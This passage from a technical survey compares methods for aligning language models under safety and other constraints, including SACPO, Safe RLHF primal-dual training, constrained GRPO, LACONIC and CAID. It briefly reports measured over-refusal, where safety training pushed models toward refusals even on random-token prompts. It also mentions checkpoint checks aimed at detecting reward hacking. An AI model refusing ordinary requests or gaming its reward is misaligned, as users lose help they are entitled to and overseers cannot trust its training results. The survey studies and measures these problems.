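Wachi and colleagues tested SACPO on the same Alpaca-7B reproduction and a version of the PKU-SafeRLHF data. GPT-4 judged helpfulness on 129 ordinary prompts and safety on 83 prompts designed to provoke harm. Using separate prompts matters because, in early trials with only provocative prompts, the judge rated very safe models as more helpful than the researchers thought they were. Running DPO first for helpfulness and then for safety produced models that beat Safe RLHF on both. KTO for helpfulness followed by DPO for safety also worked well, but DPO followed by KTO did much worse,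 and the researchers could not identify why.

Reversing the order usually gave comparable models, but they differed noticeably when the second run had a very weak KL penalty of 0.01. Wachi and colleagues suggest that the network may be unable to represent the ideal policy, or that DPO may not find it. Each run took about an hour on a machine with eight A100 GPUs.

SACPO does not find the multiplier λ. It tries many values of β/λ and compares the resulting models, which brings back the trial and error of a weighted sum. An accurate λ matters because SACPO's bound on the loss in performance grows exponentially with the error in λ divided by β. If score models are available, the dual function can be used to find a good value.

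P-SACPO is a search method that takes less compute. It trains one helpful model, and one very safe model using a deliberately large multiplier λ̄, then averages their weights in different proportions. Averaging the log-probabilities of whole responses, with a share q for the safe model, and then rescaling would give the best policy for a multiplier of qλ̄. Averaging network weights only approximates this, so the merged models still need testing. In the experiments, three proportions gave a range of trade-offs without further training, and the results were better than those from merging a helpfulness-only model with a safety-only model.

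*Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* reports better results than SACPO and results comparable to P-SACPO, also with two trained models. For a fixed multiplier, its loss is the same as that of SACPO's safety run, because the π_ref terms cancel and leave only π_r. The improvement over SACPO must therefore come from the choice of multiplier, which the method adjusts during training, or from other training details.

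### What one safety multiplier can hide

*Vulnerability Mitigation for Safety-Aligned Language Models via Debiasing* (Tran, Wachi and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by the same group, examined safety by category. It tested models trained with Safe RLHF and SACPO on 68 harmful prompts from each of 66 categories, and two safety classifiers judged the responses. The models were safer overall than the reference policy but still failed in some categories, especially adult content. Only the second-round Safe RLHF model was safe in every category, and it was less helpful than the reference policy.

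Raising the multiplier made SACPO models safer on adult content but often much less helpful. With very large multipliers and long training, some models also produced corrupted text. A single multiplier gives safety the same weight in every category, so raising it to fix the weakest category can reduce helpfulness in others. Giving adult content its own utility and margin would target that category more precisely, although Tran and colleagues did not test this.

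They found that the effect of a multiplier depends on the quality of the labels. They removed 577 of the 26,872 training pairs because a classifier rated the response labeled safer as clearly less safe. Training on the remaining 98% with the same β/λ gave a significantly safer model, but the trade-off between safety and helpfulness stayed about the same. One explanation is that contradictory labels shrink the differences in safety that DPO infers, which has the same effect as a smaller multiplier. A multiplier computed from a utility model may therefore be wrong for a DPO run on human labels. MoCAN avoids this mismatch because its labels come from the same scores as its multipliers.

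Part of the lost helpfulness came from a side effect of safety training, which made words that begin a refusal more likely even when the prompt was a string of random tokens. Tran and colleagues measured this shift and subtracted it during text generation. This made the models more helpful and left them about as safe, without retraining.

### Reranking responses without training

An engineer can also leave the model unchanged and select among its responses. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* presents a version called LARA. After calibrating λ, LARA samples N responses (20 in the experiments) to each prompt from the frozen model and returns the one with the highest r − λc, where c is the cost.

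Reranking roughly fits the theory because it chooses among complete responses, and π_λ is a reweighting of complete responses. Drawing one of the N responses at random, with probabilities proportional to exp((r − λc)/β), would approximate π_λ, and the approximation would improve as N grew. Best-of-N sampling always returns the top response instead, so a multiplier calibrated for the random draw may not meet the ceiling exactly. In the earlier experiment with progressively lower cost ceilings, the cost was slightly below the ceiling. The deliberately cautious choice of λ may explain part of this.

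N should be at least as large as the number of responses per prompt in the calibration set. With fewer responses, selection cannot move as far from the frozen model as in calibration, and the average cost may exceed the ceiling. As in calibration, a sample may contain no acceptable response, and then no multiplier can make selection return one.

Other methods apply the score while the model is writing, one token at a time. They avoid generating 20 complete responses, but they no longer follow π_λ. Under π_λ, the probability of the next token is proportional to

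π_ref(token | text so far) × E[exp(s(x,y)/β)],

where the average covers every way the reference policy might complete the response after that token. Computing it exactly is impossible in practice.

Suppose the reference policy begins with "Sure" or "Sorry" equally often. Half the completions after "Sure" have a combined score of 2 and half have a score of 0, while every completion after "Sorry" scores 1. Both openings average 1, so a method that compares expected scores would wrongly leave them equally likely, even if it predicted those scores perfectly. π_λ begins with "Sure" 61% of the time when β is 1 and almost always when β is 0.1, because the exponential gives more weight to the good completions.

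In practice, token-by-token methods also forecast imperfectly. ARGS applies a reward model trained on complete responses to unfinished ones. PARGS trains a model on partial responses but assumes that each has the same label as the complete response. CD-Q trains a model to predict the final score, and it did best of the three when combined with LARA. In the main Llama test, all three produced less helpful but more harmless responses than the unmodified model.

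That test compared the methods on 1,024 prompts, with separate 7-billion-parameter reward and cost models as judges. Best-of-20 with LARA's multiplier of 0.6 had the best trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness of the methods that leave the model unchanged. It was more helpful than SafeDPO, and about as harmless. SafeDPO is a fine-tuning method that swaps the labels of a pair when people preferred an unsafe response to a safe one. Safe RLHF, which trained the model on four A100 GPUs, had the best trade-off overall. Raising LARA's multiplier to 2.0 reduced helpfulness and made the responses only slightly more harmless.

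GPT-4o mini also rated the responses from 1 to 10, and best-of-20 scored about the same as SafeDPO. The ratings were nearly the same at multipliers of 0, 0.6 and 2.0. The paper attributes this to the judge, whose helpfulness and harmlessness ratings had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the specialised models. A judge that doesn't distinguish the two properties would miss a trade-off between them. The ratings could also be flat because the safety improvement was too small for another judge to detect. In the experiment with cost ceilings, raising the multiplier from 0 to about 0.6 lowered the average cost by only 0.63.

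### Choosing a method

MoCAN is the best choice when good score models exist and one fixed set of margins will apply to many users. It trains a single model, and the engineer can compare the measured improvement with a prediction made before training. An engineer with only preference data can use PeCAN to target a stated margin, but the number of models grows with the number of constraints, and the final model needs a separate safety test.

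SACPO suits a team that already has a helpful model and wants to make it safer, especially if the two kinds of feedback come from different sources. It is less suitable when a requirement sets an exact level, unless the team can compute the multiplier separately or has time to test several values, which takes less computation with P-SACPO.

Reranking is the only one of these methods that works when the engineer can sample from a model but cannot change its weights. It also suits thresholds that change often, since a new threshold requires only a new multiplier. However, the system must generate and score N responses for every request before it can show one. At the speeds Zhang and colleagues reported for their calibration samples, the 15 GPU-hours that MoCAN needs for training would be enough to generate and score about 230,000 responses, which would cover roughly 11,500 requests with N at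 20. This estimate is rough because the hardware and models differ, but a busy service would pass that number of requests quickly.

A team can also use reranking to test a proposed margin before training. Twenty responses per prompt are enough to show people how the margin changes the answers, and the team can then revise it.

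## Adjusting the model and the multipliers during training

A multiplier computed before training depends on a prediction of how the trained model will score. A primal–dual method instead measures the scores during training and adjusts the multipliers to match. It doesn't need a formula for the best policy or a large calibration sample, and the measured scores already reflect the limits of what the network can represent. However, each adjustment changes the training objective, so the model and the multipliers can oscillate.

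### The primal–dual loop

Each iteration has four steps.

1. Draw a batch of prompts and sample responses from the current model.
2. Score each response with r + λ·g, using the current multipliers.
3. Train the model on these scores for one or a few steps, with PPO, GRPO or a similar method and the usual KL penalty.
4. Estimate the slack of each constraint, E_π[g_j] − E_ref[g_j] − b_j, and replace λ_j with max(0, λ_j − τ × slack), where τ is the multiplier's step size.

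When a constraint is violated, its multiplier rises, so the next policy step puts more weight on that utility. The multiplier falls towards zero when the utility exceeds its threshold. The calculation before training uses the same rule, but here the slack is computed from the current model's responses. If the loop converges, the result satisfies complementary slackness.

The slack estimate is noisy. If a utility has a standard deviation of 4 across responses, its average over 256 independent responses has a standard error of 0.25. Scoring reference responses to the same prompts removes the noise that comes from some prompts being easier than others.

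### Safe RLHF's version

Dai and colleagues built this loop on PPO. They estimated one advantage (how much better a response did than expected) for reward and another for cost, and trained the model on the combination

(A_r − λA_c)/(1 + λ).

Dividing by 1 + λ stops the updates from growing with the multiplier, but it also changes the problem slightly. Dai and colleagues subtract the KL penalty from the reward and add it to the cost, so the combined score of a response is (r − λc)/(1 + λ) − β ln(π/π_ref). Multiplying through by 1 + λ shows that the penalty on r − λc is β(1 + λ). With a multiplier of 4, their β of 0.1 acts like a β of 0.5 in the standard formulation, so a multiplier from the dual function can't be used in their code unchanged. As λ grows, the first term of the score approaches −c while the weight on the KL penalty stays at β, which limits how safe the multiplier can make the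 model.

The multiplier update works on a logarithm:

ln λ ← ln λ + αλJ_C,

where J_C is a moving average of the cost minus the ceiling, and α is a step size of 0.01 in the first round and 0.04 later. This keeps λ positive without a floor. For small steps it changes λ by about αλ²J_C, so a multiplier of 0.1 moves a hundred times more slowly than a multiplier of 1. If λ has shrunk while the model was safe, it will be slow to respond when the model becomes unsafe again.

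Human evaluators judged 53.08% of the Alpaca-7B reproduction's responses harmful. After the three rounds of training, each with new human comparisons and new score models, that share was 2.45%. In human comparisons, the final model gained 364 Elo points on helpfulness and 238 on harmlessness. By the usual Elo formula, people would prefer its answers to the original model's about 89% of the time for helpfulness and 80% for harmlessness. With GPT-4 as the judge, the gains were 245 points on helpfulness and 268 on harmlessness.

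These gains come from the whole project, including the new data and score models, so the comparison with fixed weights better isolates the effect of the moving multiplier. Weights of 1 and 2 avoided the lopsided results of the more extreme weights, but they improved the models less than Safe RLHF did. In theory, some fixed weight leads to the same policy as the multiplier, so either the right weight was not among the seven that Dai and colleagues tried, or changing the weight during training helped PPO find a better model.

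A training run took 10 to 20 hours on eight GPUs, while each round of data collection took about three weeks. The project spent about $70,000 on annotation and $120,000 on training equipment.

### Why the model and the multiplier can circle each other

The multiplier responds to accumulated violations. It rises as long as the model misses the threshold, so by the time the model meets it, the multiplier is already too high. The model then becomes safer than the threshold requires, and the multiplier falls until it is too low.

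Li and colleagues give an example with one prompt and two responses. The risky response has a reward of 1 and a safety score of −0.7, and the safe response has a reward of 0 and a safety score of 0.3. The average safety score must be at least 0, so the policy can give the risky response at most 30% of the time. The reference policy gives it exactly 30% of the time, and β is 0.05. The reference policy is already the solution, with a multiplier of 1. At that multiplier, both responses have a combined score of 0.3, so neither is favored over the other.

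Let p be the probability of the risky response and u the amount by which its log-odds, ln[p/(1 − p)], exceed the reference policy's. With Li and colleagues' step size of 0.6 for both the policy and the multiplier, the updates are

u ← u + 0.6[(1 − λ) − 0.05u],
λ ← max(0, λ + 0.6(p − 0.3)).

Suppose training starts at the reference policy with the multiplier λ = 0, and each update to the policy or λ uses the other's previous value. Because safety initially has no weight in the objective, the policy moves towards the risky response. After six steps it gives that response more than 80% of the time, and λ has only just passed 1. The multiplier continues to rise, reaching 2.3 at step 12, and by step 20 the probability of the risky response is below 1%.

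To see whether such swings die out, we can linearise the updates near the solution, where p − 0.3 is approximately 0.3 × 0.7 × u = 0.21u. Write v for λ − 1, α for the policy's step size and τ for the multiplier's. Then

u′ = (1 − αβ)u − αv,
v′ = v + 0.21τu.

For all but very small τ, the eigenvalues of this system are a complex pair, so u and v rotate around the solution. Each step multiplies the size of the swings by the square root of the determinant, 1 − αβ + 0.21ατ. The swings shrink only if

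τ < β/0.21 ≈ 0.24.

At 0.6 the swings grow by 2.3% per step, which compounds to about two-thirds over each 23-step cycle. The policy's step size cancels out of the condition, so lowering it slows the growth but does not stop it. Without a KL penalty, β is zero and the swings grow for any τ.

The same calculation works for any single constraint if the policy takes exact steps of this kind, with the variance of the utility across responses to the same prompt, averaged over prompts, in place of 0.21. The limit on τ is then the inverse of the dual function's curvature at the solution. An engineer can estimate this curvature from scored reference responses. The curvature of about 7.4 implied by Huang and colleagues' predictions would give a limit of about 0.14. PPO takes less regular steps, so this limit is only a starting point.

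The order of the updates matters as much as their size. If the multiplier update uses the new policy's slack, the determinant becomes 1 − αβ, or 0.97 in the example, for any τ up to about 31. The swings then shrink by about 1.5% per step, even at τ = 0.6. Li and colleagues' general template uses this order, but the baseline in their example diverges, as it would with simultaneous updates.

Alternating the updates works better than making them simultaneously and adds no computation. If a program trains the model on a batch and then updates λ from the same batch, the updates are simultaneous because λ is updated using the old policy's slack. They alternate if the program updates λ first and then uses the new λ to score the batch for the policy step. Starting λ at the value computed by the one-shot method also avoids the large first swing. In the example, starting at λ = 1 would leave the policy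 where it is.

### Why a good average is not enough

Many convergence proofs for primal–dual methods cover only the average over all iterations. *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Kline and Wei, 2026) proves that, with enough feedback and long enough conversations, the average shortfall in reward and the shortfall of the average utility from its threshold both shrink as 1/√T after T iterations. An overly safe model at one iteration can therefore offset an unsafe one at another. The paper's experiment used a simulated problem with 10 states and 4 actions, where running every iteration's policy is easy.

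In the two-response example, one model gives the risky response 60% of the time and another never gives it, so their average is 30%, exactly the limit. To deploy that average, a company would have to keep both models and choose one at random for each request. Averaging their weights would produce a third model that might not meet the limit. A company that deploys only the last model from training may get either the one that gives the risky response 60% of the time or the one that never does.

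Dai and colleagues compared checkpoints from the same run instead of automatically keeping the last one. They used a small human evaluation and score models trained on data from all three rounds, mainly to detect reward hacking. The same comparison would also detect a run that stops at a bad point in the cycle, provided that some checkpoint is good on both counts.

### Optimistic updates

Another remedy is to act on a forecast. If g_t is the gradient for the multiplier at step t, an optimistic update uses

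2g_t − g_{t−1}

in its place, which extends the latest change by one more step. When the model is still unsafe but improving quickly, the multiplier stops rising sooner. In the linearised example with both step sizes at 0.6, applying this correction to the multiplier alone turns growth of 2.3% per step into shrinkage of 1.3%, even with simultaneous updates.

Li and colleagues' full method forecasts both the policy and the multipliers, then uses the forecasts to update them. For the ideal problem over all policies, they prove that the last policy and the last multipliers approach the solution, and that a bound on their distance from it shrinks by a constant factor at every step. The proof assumes strict feasibility and bounded scores, as well as the minimum reference probability mentioned earlier. For a neural network, training is guaranteed to reach a neighbourhood of the solution whose size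 depends on the errors in the policy updates.

The proof also needs suitable step sizes. Li and colleagues give the example 1/(3R√m), where m is the number of constraints and R is the largest possible score. For a single cost model with scores up to 20, the step size would be about 0.017.

Li and colleagues tested the correction on the Alpaca-7B reproduction, with the first-round Safe RLHF reward and cost models. They trained the model with ordinary PPO and applied the correction only to the multiplier's update, which was on a logarithmic scale. The optimistic version ended with higher reward and better safety scores than the plain one. But they deliberately chose step sizes that would make the plain version unstable. Their learning rate for the policy was about five times Safe RLHF's, and their step size for the multiplier was 0.5, compared with 0.01 to 0.04 in Safe RLHF. The test shows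 that the correction can improve a run that would otherwise be unstable, but not whether it improves one with ordinary settings.

A related technique takes a trial step for both players, measures the gradients there, and uses them for the real step from the original point. In *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove that a version of this look-ahead method converges under additional assumptions. They tried it on a small simulated problem, but used plain updates in their test on a language model with 70 million parameters.

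### Several constraints under GRPO

GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which causes a separate problem when combining several terms. The obvious way to add constraints is to compute r − λ₁c₁ − λ₂c₂ for each response and normalise the sum. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* shows that the standard deviation then depends on every multiplier, so changing one multiplier changes the weight of all the other terms.

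In an example with four responses, the rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0. The first and third responses violate constraint 1, and the first and fourth violate constraint 2. The reward and the two constraint terms are uncorrelated, and each has a standard deviation of 0.5. With both multipliers at 1, their sum has a standard deviation of 0.87. The reward and each constraint therefore have a weight of 0.5/0.87 = 0.58 per standard deviation of their own term. If λ₁ rises to 3 to enforce constraint 1 more strongly, the standard deviation of the sum rises to 1.66, with these results:

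| Term | Weight when λ₁ = 1 | Weight when λ₁ = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0.58 | 0.30 |
| Constraint 1 | 0.58 | 0.90 |
| Constraint 2 | 0.58 | 0.30 |

Tripling λ₁ raised the weight of constraint 1 by only 57% and almost halved the weights of the reward and constraint 2. If every prompt had the same standard deviation, this would just rescale the update. But on prompts where no response violates constraint 1, the reward and constraint 2 each keep a weight of 0.71. Raising λ₁ therefore weakens constraint 2 only on prompts where some responses violate constraint 1.

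The paper addresses this by normalising the reward and each cost separately, then combining them with the multipliers. In the example, the weights become 1, 3 and 1 when λ₁ rises to 3, and the reward and constraint 2 keep a weight of 1 on every prompt where they vary. The paper's own version also scales these weights to sum to 1, so raising one multiplier still lowers the other weights.

Separate normalisation has its own drawback, because each multiplier then applies per standard deviation of the cost, which differs from prompt to prompt. If one response in eight violates a constraint, its normalised cost is 2.6, but if four do, each has a normalised cost of 1. The paper acknowledges that this no longer preserves the original Lagrangian. A run that settles can still meet its thresholds, but its policy may not have the highest reward among those that do, and multipliers from the dual function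 no longer apply.

The paper tested both versions in three settings. In a small grid world, an agent had to reach a goal while stepping on lava at most 1% of the time and running low on battery at most 1% of the time. Normalising the sum pushed both rates almost to zero early on and kept them there, even though the learned multipliers were small. Normalising each term before summing gave more consistent results over five runs and let both rates rise towards the permitted 1%.

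In the second setting, a driving benchmark, the researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter vision-language model to plan routes. The model had to avoid at-fault collisions, stay within the drivable area and follow the correct direction, each in 99% of scenes. The third setting was school mathematics, where the objective was brevity and the constraints covered correctness, format and whether the answer was an integer. The table also includes PPO with multipliers.

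| Test | Sum normalised | Each term normalised | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving score, real scenes | 0.743 | 0.774 | 0.737 |
| Driving score, synthetic scenes | 0.436 | 0.516 | 0.536 |
| Correct answers, 1.5 billion parameters | 64.0% | 71.2% | 60.4% |
| Correct answers, 3 billion parameters | 75.1% | 80.2% | 64.2% |
| Correct answers, 7 billion parameters | 73.1% | 88.7% | 89.1% |

Normalising each term first gave better results than normalising the sum in every row. Part of the gain in mathematics came from doing worse on the objective, since the 7-billion-parameter model's answers grew from 120 tokens to 257. The driving models also missed their thresholds. Even with separate normalisation, the model stayed on the drivable area in only 92.8% of real scenes and 83.0% of synthetic ones. When the sum was normalised, the drivable-area constraint had almost all the weight but compliance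 still fell short of the target, so a large multiplier does not show that the model is responding to it.

### A budget for response length

*LACONIC* applies the primal–dual loop to a constraint that needs no learned score. The model must solve mathematics problems with an average response length of at most B tokens. For a response of length L, the natural cost is (L − B)/B, which is positive above the budget and negative below it. In the experiments, training with this cost soon collapsed into extremely short, useless responses.

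GRPO's normalisation helps explain the collapse. When every response in a group is correct, all have a reward of 1 and differ only in length. Dividing by the group's standard deviation then cancels the multiplier λ, so a λ of 0.001 favours shorter responses as strongly as a λ of 1. Because the cost is linear, this happens even when every response is already within the budget.

*LACONIC* trains the model with the clipped cost max((L − B)/B, 0), where L is the response length and B is the token budget, so the cost is zero for every response within the budget. The multiplier depends on the average length of the batch, rising when that average exceeds the budget and falling when it does not. With a budget of 1,500 tokens, the clipped cost gave an average accuracy of 48.3% with 2,119 tokens per response, while the linear cost gave 47.4% with 3,281 tokens.

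The method also caps the multiplier so that a correct answer of the maximum length L_max still scores above a wrong answer that fits the budget B. This requires λ < B/(L_max − B). For a budget of 1,500 tokens and a maximum of 4,000, the limit is 0.6. However, the budget may go unmet if meeting it would take a multiplier above the cap.

| Starting model and training | Accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
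| DeepScaleR-1.5B, no further training | 51.1% | 5,176 |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B, GRPO | 48.4% | 3,484 |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B, *LACONIC* with B = 2,000 | 50.3% | 2,462 |
| DeepSeek-1.5B, no further training | 46.7% | 9,940 |
| DeepSeek-1.5B, GRPO | 44.5% | 4,892 |
| DeepSeek-1.5B, *LACONIC* with B = 1,500 | 44.6% | 2,914 |

These figures are averages over four mathematics benchmarks. Average length stayed near the budget during training, but on the benchmarks it exceeded the budget by 23% for one model and 94% for the other. The benchmark problems differed from the training problems, and the models could write up to 32,000 tokens, compared with 4,000 during training.

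Raising the multiplier's step size from 0.002 to 0.01, with a lower cap for the larger step, made little difference once training had stabilised. The theoretical guarantee is weak by comparison, ensuring only that clipping lowers accuracy by at most B/L_max on a task marked right or wrong. With a budget B of 2,000 and a maximum L_max of 4,000, that bound is 50 percentage points.

### When one objective falls as the others rise

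Even stable multipliers do not ensure that every score improves. Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, derive a rule for what a small policy step does to each score. If the step raises the probability of responses in proportion to exp(ηs), where s is the combined score and η is small, the average of utility g_j changes by approximately

η E_x Cov_π(g_j, s).

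A utility improves if responses with a high combined score also tend to score well on that utility. With one constraint, s = r + λg, so the covariance is Cov(g, r) + λVar(g), and the utility improves only when

λ > −Cov(g, r)/Var(g).

In the two-response example, the covariance at the reference policy is −0.21 and the variance is 0.21, so safety starts to improve only when λ exceeds 1. With several constraints, raising λ₁ can lower g₂ if the two utilities are negatively correlated. The covariances also change as the model changes, so a multiplier that worked early in training may later be too small.

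Lu and Jiang trained models on mathematics problems for accuracy, brevity and clarity. They compared nine existing ways of combining the scores, including a primal–dual method, with one of their own. They counted a run as showing interference if one score fell well below its peak while another improved. This happened in 19 of 30 runs on three small models, and accuracy was always the score that fell. Eighteen of these runs were on two Qwen2.5 models. On a Qwen3 model trained in the same way, only the fixed weighted sum caused interference.

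The Qwen2.5 base model reached a final accuracy of 53.5% when trained for accuracy alone and 35.9% when trained on the fixed weighted sum of all three scores, so most of the decline came from combining objectives. The primal–dual method reached 44%, but its accuracy also fell at least 10 points from its peak. Such a fall does not necessarily violate a constraint, because a multiplier responds only when a score drops below its threshold.

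Lu and Jiang's method, COVER, reacts earlier. It tracks the covariance between each score and the weight that training gives each response, and raises a score's weight when this covariance drops below a target. In one set of runs, its strictest target raised final accuracy from 35.8% to 43.5%, but made responses somewhat less brief. COVER failed on a summarisation task, where summaries shrank to about four tokens and lost most of their content. The covariance had rarely been negative there, but the rule describes only one small step and cannot predict the effect of many.

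COVER cannot replace a multiplier, because it never lowers a weight and its target is a covariance instead of a level. But an engineer can record the same covariances during a primal–dual run, and a falling value gives some warning before the average score drops. If accuracy must stay above a given level, it needs its own threshold, set close enough to the current score for the multiplier to take effect before much accuracy is lost.

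## Retraining under revised multipliers

The one-shot method computes its multipliers as if training could produce any policy. A real network is more limited, so it can miss the thresholds even when the multipliers are right for the ideal problem. A multi-shot method trains the model, measures how far the model is from meeting the thresholds, revises the multipliers and trains again.

### When the network cannot match the ideal policy

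Suppose half of all prompts are risky and half are ordinary, and the model can only answer or refuse. Answering always earns a reward of 1. Refusing a risky prompt scores 1 on harmlessness, and every other response scores 0. The reference policy refuses half the time, so its average harmlessness is 0.25. With β at 1, a margin of 0.125 requires the trained policy to refuse 75% of risky prompts. The one-shot calculation gives a multiplier of 1 + ln 3 ≈ 2.10, and the ideal policy then refuses 75% of risky prompts and 27% of ordinary ones.

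Now suppose the network cannot distinguish the two kinds of prompt, so it must refuse both equally often. A refusal loses 1 point of reward and gains λ points on half the prompts, so the network's best refusal rate is σ(λ/2 − 1). At a multiplier of 2.10, it refuses 51% of prompts, and harmlessness improves by 0.006 instead of 0.125. Reaching 75% requires a multiplier of 4.20, twice the one-shot value. The network can therefore meet the margin only by also refusing 75% of ordinary prompts.

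Let D_p(λ) be the highest value of the Lagrangian that the network can reach with the multipliers fixed at λ. Any policy π falls short of the dual function D(λ) by β KL(π ‖ π_λ), so

D(λ) − D_p(λ) = β min_θ KL(π_θ ‖ π_λ),

where θ stands for the network's parameters. This difference is one way to express the parametrization gap. In the example it is 0.13 at the one-shot multiplier.

Real networks can distinguish a recipe from a weapon, so their gap should be much smaller. But short training runs, limited data and fine-tuning methods that change few parameters can prevent a model from reaching π_λ. Someone who measures only the average utility can't tell the resulting misses apart.

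### The CAID loop

Zhang and colleagues call their multi-shot method CAID. It repeats the one-shot procedure with a measurement in between.

1. Compute the one-shot multipliers from the reference policy's scored responses.
2. Train the model on the combined score r + λ·g.
3. Sample responses from the trained model and average each utility.
4. Compute the slack of each constraint and update the multipliers by the same rule as before.
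5. Return to step 2 with the new multipliers and the original reference policy.

In the example, a step size of 16 (the inverse of D_p's greatest curvature) takes the multiplier from 2.10 to 4.00 and then 4.15. The models trained with these three multipliers refuse 51%, 73% and 75% of prompts, respectively.

The gradient of D_p is the trained model's slack, so step 4 is gradient descent on D_p. D_p is the maximum of many functions that are each linear in λ, so it is convex in λ even though training the network is not a convex problem. The model finishes training before each multiplier update, which removes the lag that makes the model and multipliers oscillate when they change together. Li and colleagues list this approach among the ways to stabilise constrained training.

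The measurement in step 3 is easier than the first calculation. Calculating one-shot multipliers requires many responses per prompt because the responses are reweighted to represent a different policy. In step 3, the responses already come from the policy being measured, so a plain average is unbiased even with one response per prompt. For a fixed number of responses, spreading them over more prompts gives a less noisy estimate of the slack.

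### What the theory guarantees

Let P* be the best objective over all policies that meet the margins, and let D_p* be the lowest value of D_p. Zhang and colleagues use ν for the size of the parametrization gap and prove that

P* − D_p* = O(ν).

The trained policy's reward and utilities provably differ from those of the ideal constrained policy by O(√ν). Reducing this bound tenfold therefore requires making the gap ν a hundred times smaller.

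A simplified argument shows where the square root comes from. Suppose that for every λ the network comes within ν of D(λ). Then D_p lies between D − ν and D, so its minimum is within ν of P*. The same condition means that β KL(π_θ ‖ π_λ) is at most ν. By Pinsker's inequality, the average of a utility with range R then differs between the network and π_λ by at most

R √(ν/(2β)).

With β at 0.1 and a cost model whose scores span 40 points, a ν of only 0.001 allows an error of 2.8 points, which is as large as many of the margins in the experiments. Zhang and colleagues do not measure ν, so the theorem gives no numerical error bound for any particular model.

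The argument above also applies to a network trained once with the one-shot multipliers, and Zhang and colleagues prove a √ν bound for that case too. Both methods therefore have errors of the same order, and the case for retraining depends on experiments.

The proofs require the language model to be able to exceed every margin by an amount that grows with ν, as described earlier. It must also approximate every possible policy to within ν, including policies that treat two nearly identical prompts in opposite ways.

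Another assumption is that the dual function is strongly convex, meaning that its curvature never drops below some positive number. This curvature comes from variation in the utilities. A model that refuses almost everything shows very little variation, so the assumption is plausible only over a limited range of multipliers. An engineer can check that range with scored samples.

Step 2 should find the best network for the current multipliers, but ordinary training only approximates it. Even with perfect training, retraining may jump between two quite different networks if D_p has a corner at its minimum, where both networks have the same Lagrangian value and one violates a threshold. It therefore helps to save every model and keep the one with the highest reward among those that meet all the thresholds.

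### One safety margin

Zhang and colleagues compared one-shot and multi-shot training on the PKU-SafeRLHF data with safety margins from 3 to 9. Each multiplier update used 600 prompts with 64 responses per prompt, and both methods trained for the same number of epochs (passes through the data). The one-shot models fell short of the small margins and overshot the large ones.

Retraining did not correct this at every margin. At a margin of 9, the one-shot model improved safety by 9.57 and the multi-shot model by 11.42, so the overshoot grew from 0.57 to 2.42. A positive multiplier at the optimum would leave no overshoot, which suggests this run stopped before its multiplier had settled. The multi-shot results for margins of 3 and 4 are identical, so they count as at most one result.

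The network's representational limits may contribute little to the shortfalls at small margins. With the same cost model, Huang and colleagues' one-shot models came within about 0.4 points of predicted improvements ranging from 2.8 to 5.4. The larger errors that Zhang and colleagues saw could come from differences in training settings or in the estimated multipliers. Retraining can correct such errors too, since it responds to the measured slack whatever the cause.

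### The cost of a second margin

The second experiment, part of which appeared earlier, sets margins on both harmlessness and humour. Zhang and colleagues ran it on HH-RLHF, a set of human comparisons published by Anthropic.

Two of the results given earlier need a correction. The models trained for harmlessness and humour margins of (0.20, 0.20) and (0.30, 1.20) missed their margins, so their helpfulness scores do not show how much helpfulness is lost by meeting them. The (0.20, 0.20) model gave the best result in the experiment. The (0.30, 1.20) model is the reason that raising the humour margin from 0.30 to 1.20 appeared to reduce helpfulness by only 0.15. A model that met both margins might have lost more.

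The other three pairs given earlier don't have this problem. Between (0.30, 0.30) and (0.70, 0.25), harmlessness rose by 0.40 and helpfulness fell by 0.39, or about 1 point for each point of harmlessness. Between (0.70, 0.25) and (1.00, 1.00), harmlessness rose by another 0.30, humour rose by 0.75, and helpfulness fell by 0.62. If each point of harmlessness still reduced helpfulness by 1 point, humour accounts for the other 0.32. If each point of humour reduced helpfulness by only 0.17, as the doubtful comparison suggests, the reduction for each point of harmlessness had risen to about 1.65.

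The theory predicts that each further increase of the same size in a margin lowers the best attainable objective by at least as much as the one before, because that objective is a concave function of the margins. When two utilities are correlated, a stricter margin on one can also change how much the objective falls when the other margin is raised. To measure each margin's effect on the objective separately, an engineer would raise one margin at a time from a common starting point and keep only the models that meet both margins.

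### Constrained DPO

Liu, Zheng and Sun (2024) alternated DPO with multiplier updates before CAID did, in *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization*. They started from a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model fine-tuned on the safety dataset BeaverTails. They scored each response in 15,000 pairs from that dataset once for reward and once for cost, so relabelling the data for a new multiplier takes only simple arithmetic on four stored numbers per pair.

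In each round, the method labels the response with the higher r − λc as preferred and trains the model with DPO. It then draws 4 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, measures their average cost and moves λ by 0.04 times the difference between that average and the ceiling. With a ceiling of 0 and a starting value of 0.5, λ settled near 0.4 over 15 rounds. The method returns the model with the highest reward among those that stayed below the ceiling.

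Storing the scores saves memory, but the cost model has to be loaded again after every round to score the new responses. Training used small added matrices instead of full fine-tuning and fit on one 40-gigabyte GPU.

The test used 2,000 new prompts with 5 responses each. The DPO model in the table learned from labels based on reward alone, so it corresponds to λ = 0.

| Model | Multiplier | Average reward | Average cost |
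|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | none | 1.78 | 10.63 |
| DPO | 0 | 6.16 | 12.45 |
| Constrained DPO | 0.4 | 4.26 | −0.58 |
| Constrained DPO | 1 | 2.90 | −9.47 |
| Safe RLHF, first round | varied in training | 0.39 | −11.64 |

The model with λ at 0.4 improved on the reference policy by 11.21, more than the margin of 10.63 that corresponds to a ceiling of 0 here. Individual costs had a standard deviation of 16.70, which puts the standard error of the average between 0.17 and 0.37, depending on how similar the responses to one prompt are. The model therefore probably met the ceiling on these prompts, but many of its responses were still harmful. When a prompt asked how to smuggle illegal goods, it described a method, while the model with λ at 1 discussed licences and customs declarations instead.

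Liu and colleagues conclude that constrained DPO earns more reward than Safe RLHF under the same safety constraint. But the Safe RLHF model came from a different starting model and was far safer than the constraint required, so the extra safety may explain much of its lower reward. The model with λ = 1 is a closer comparison, and its reward is 2.5 points higher than the Safe RLHF model's and its cost 2.2 points higher.

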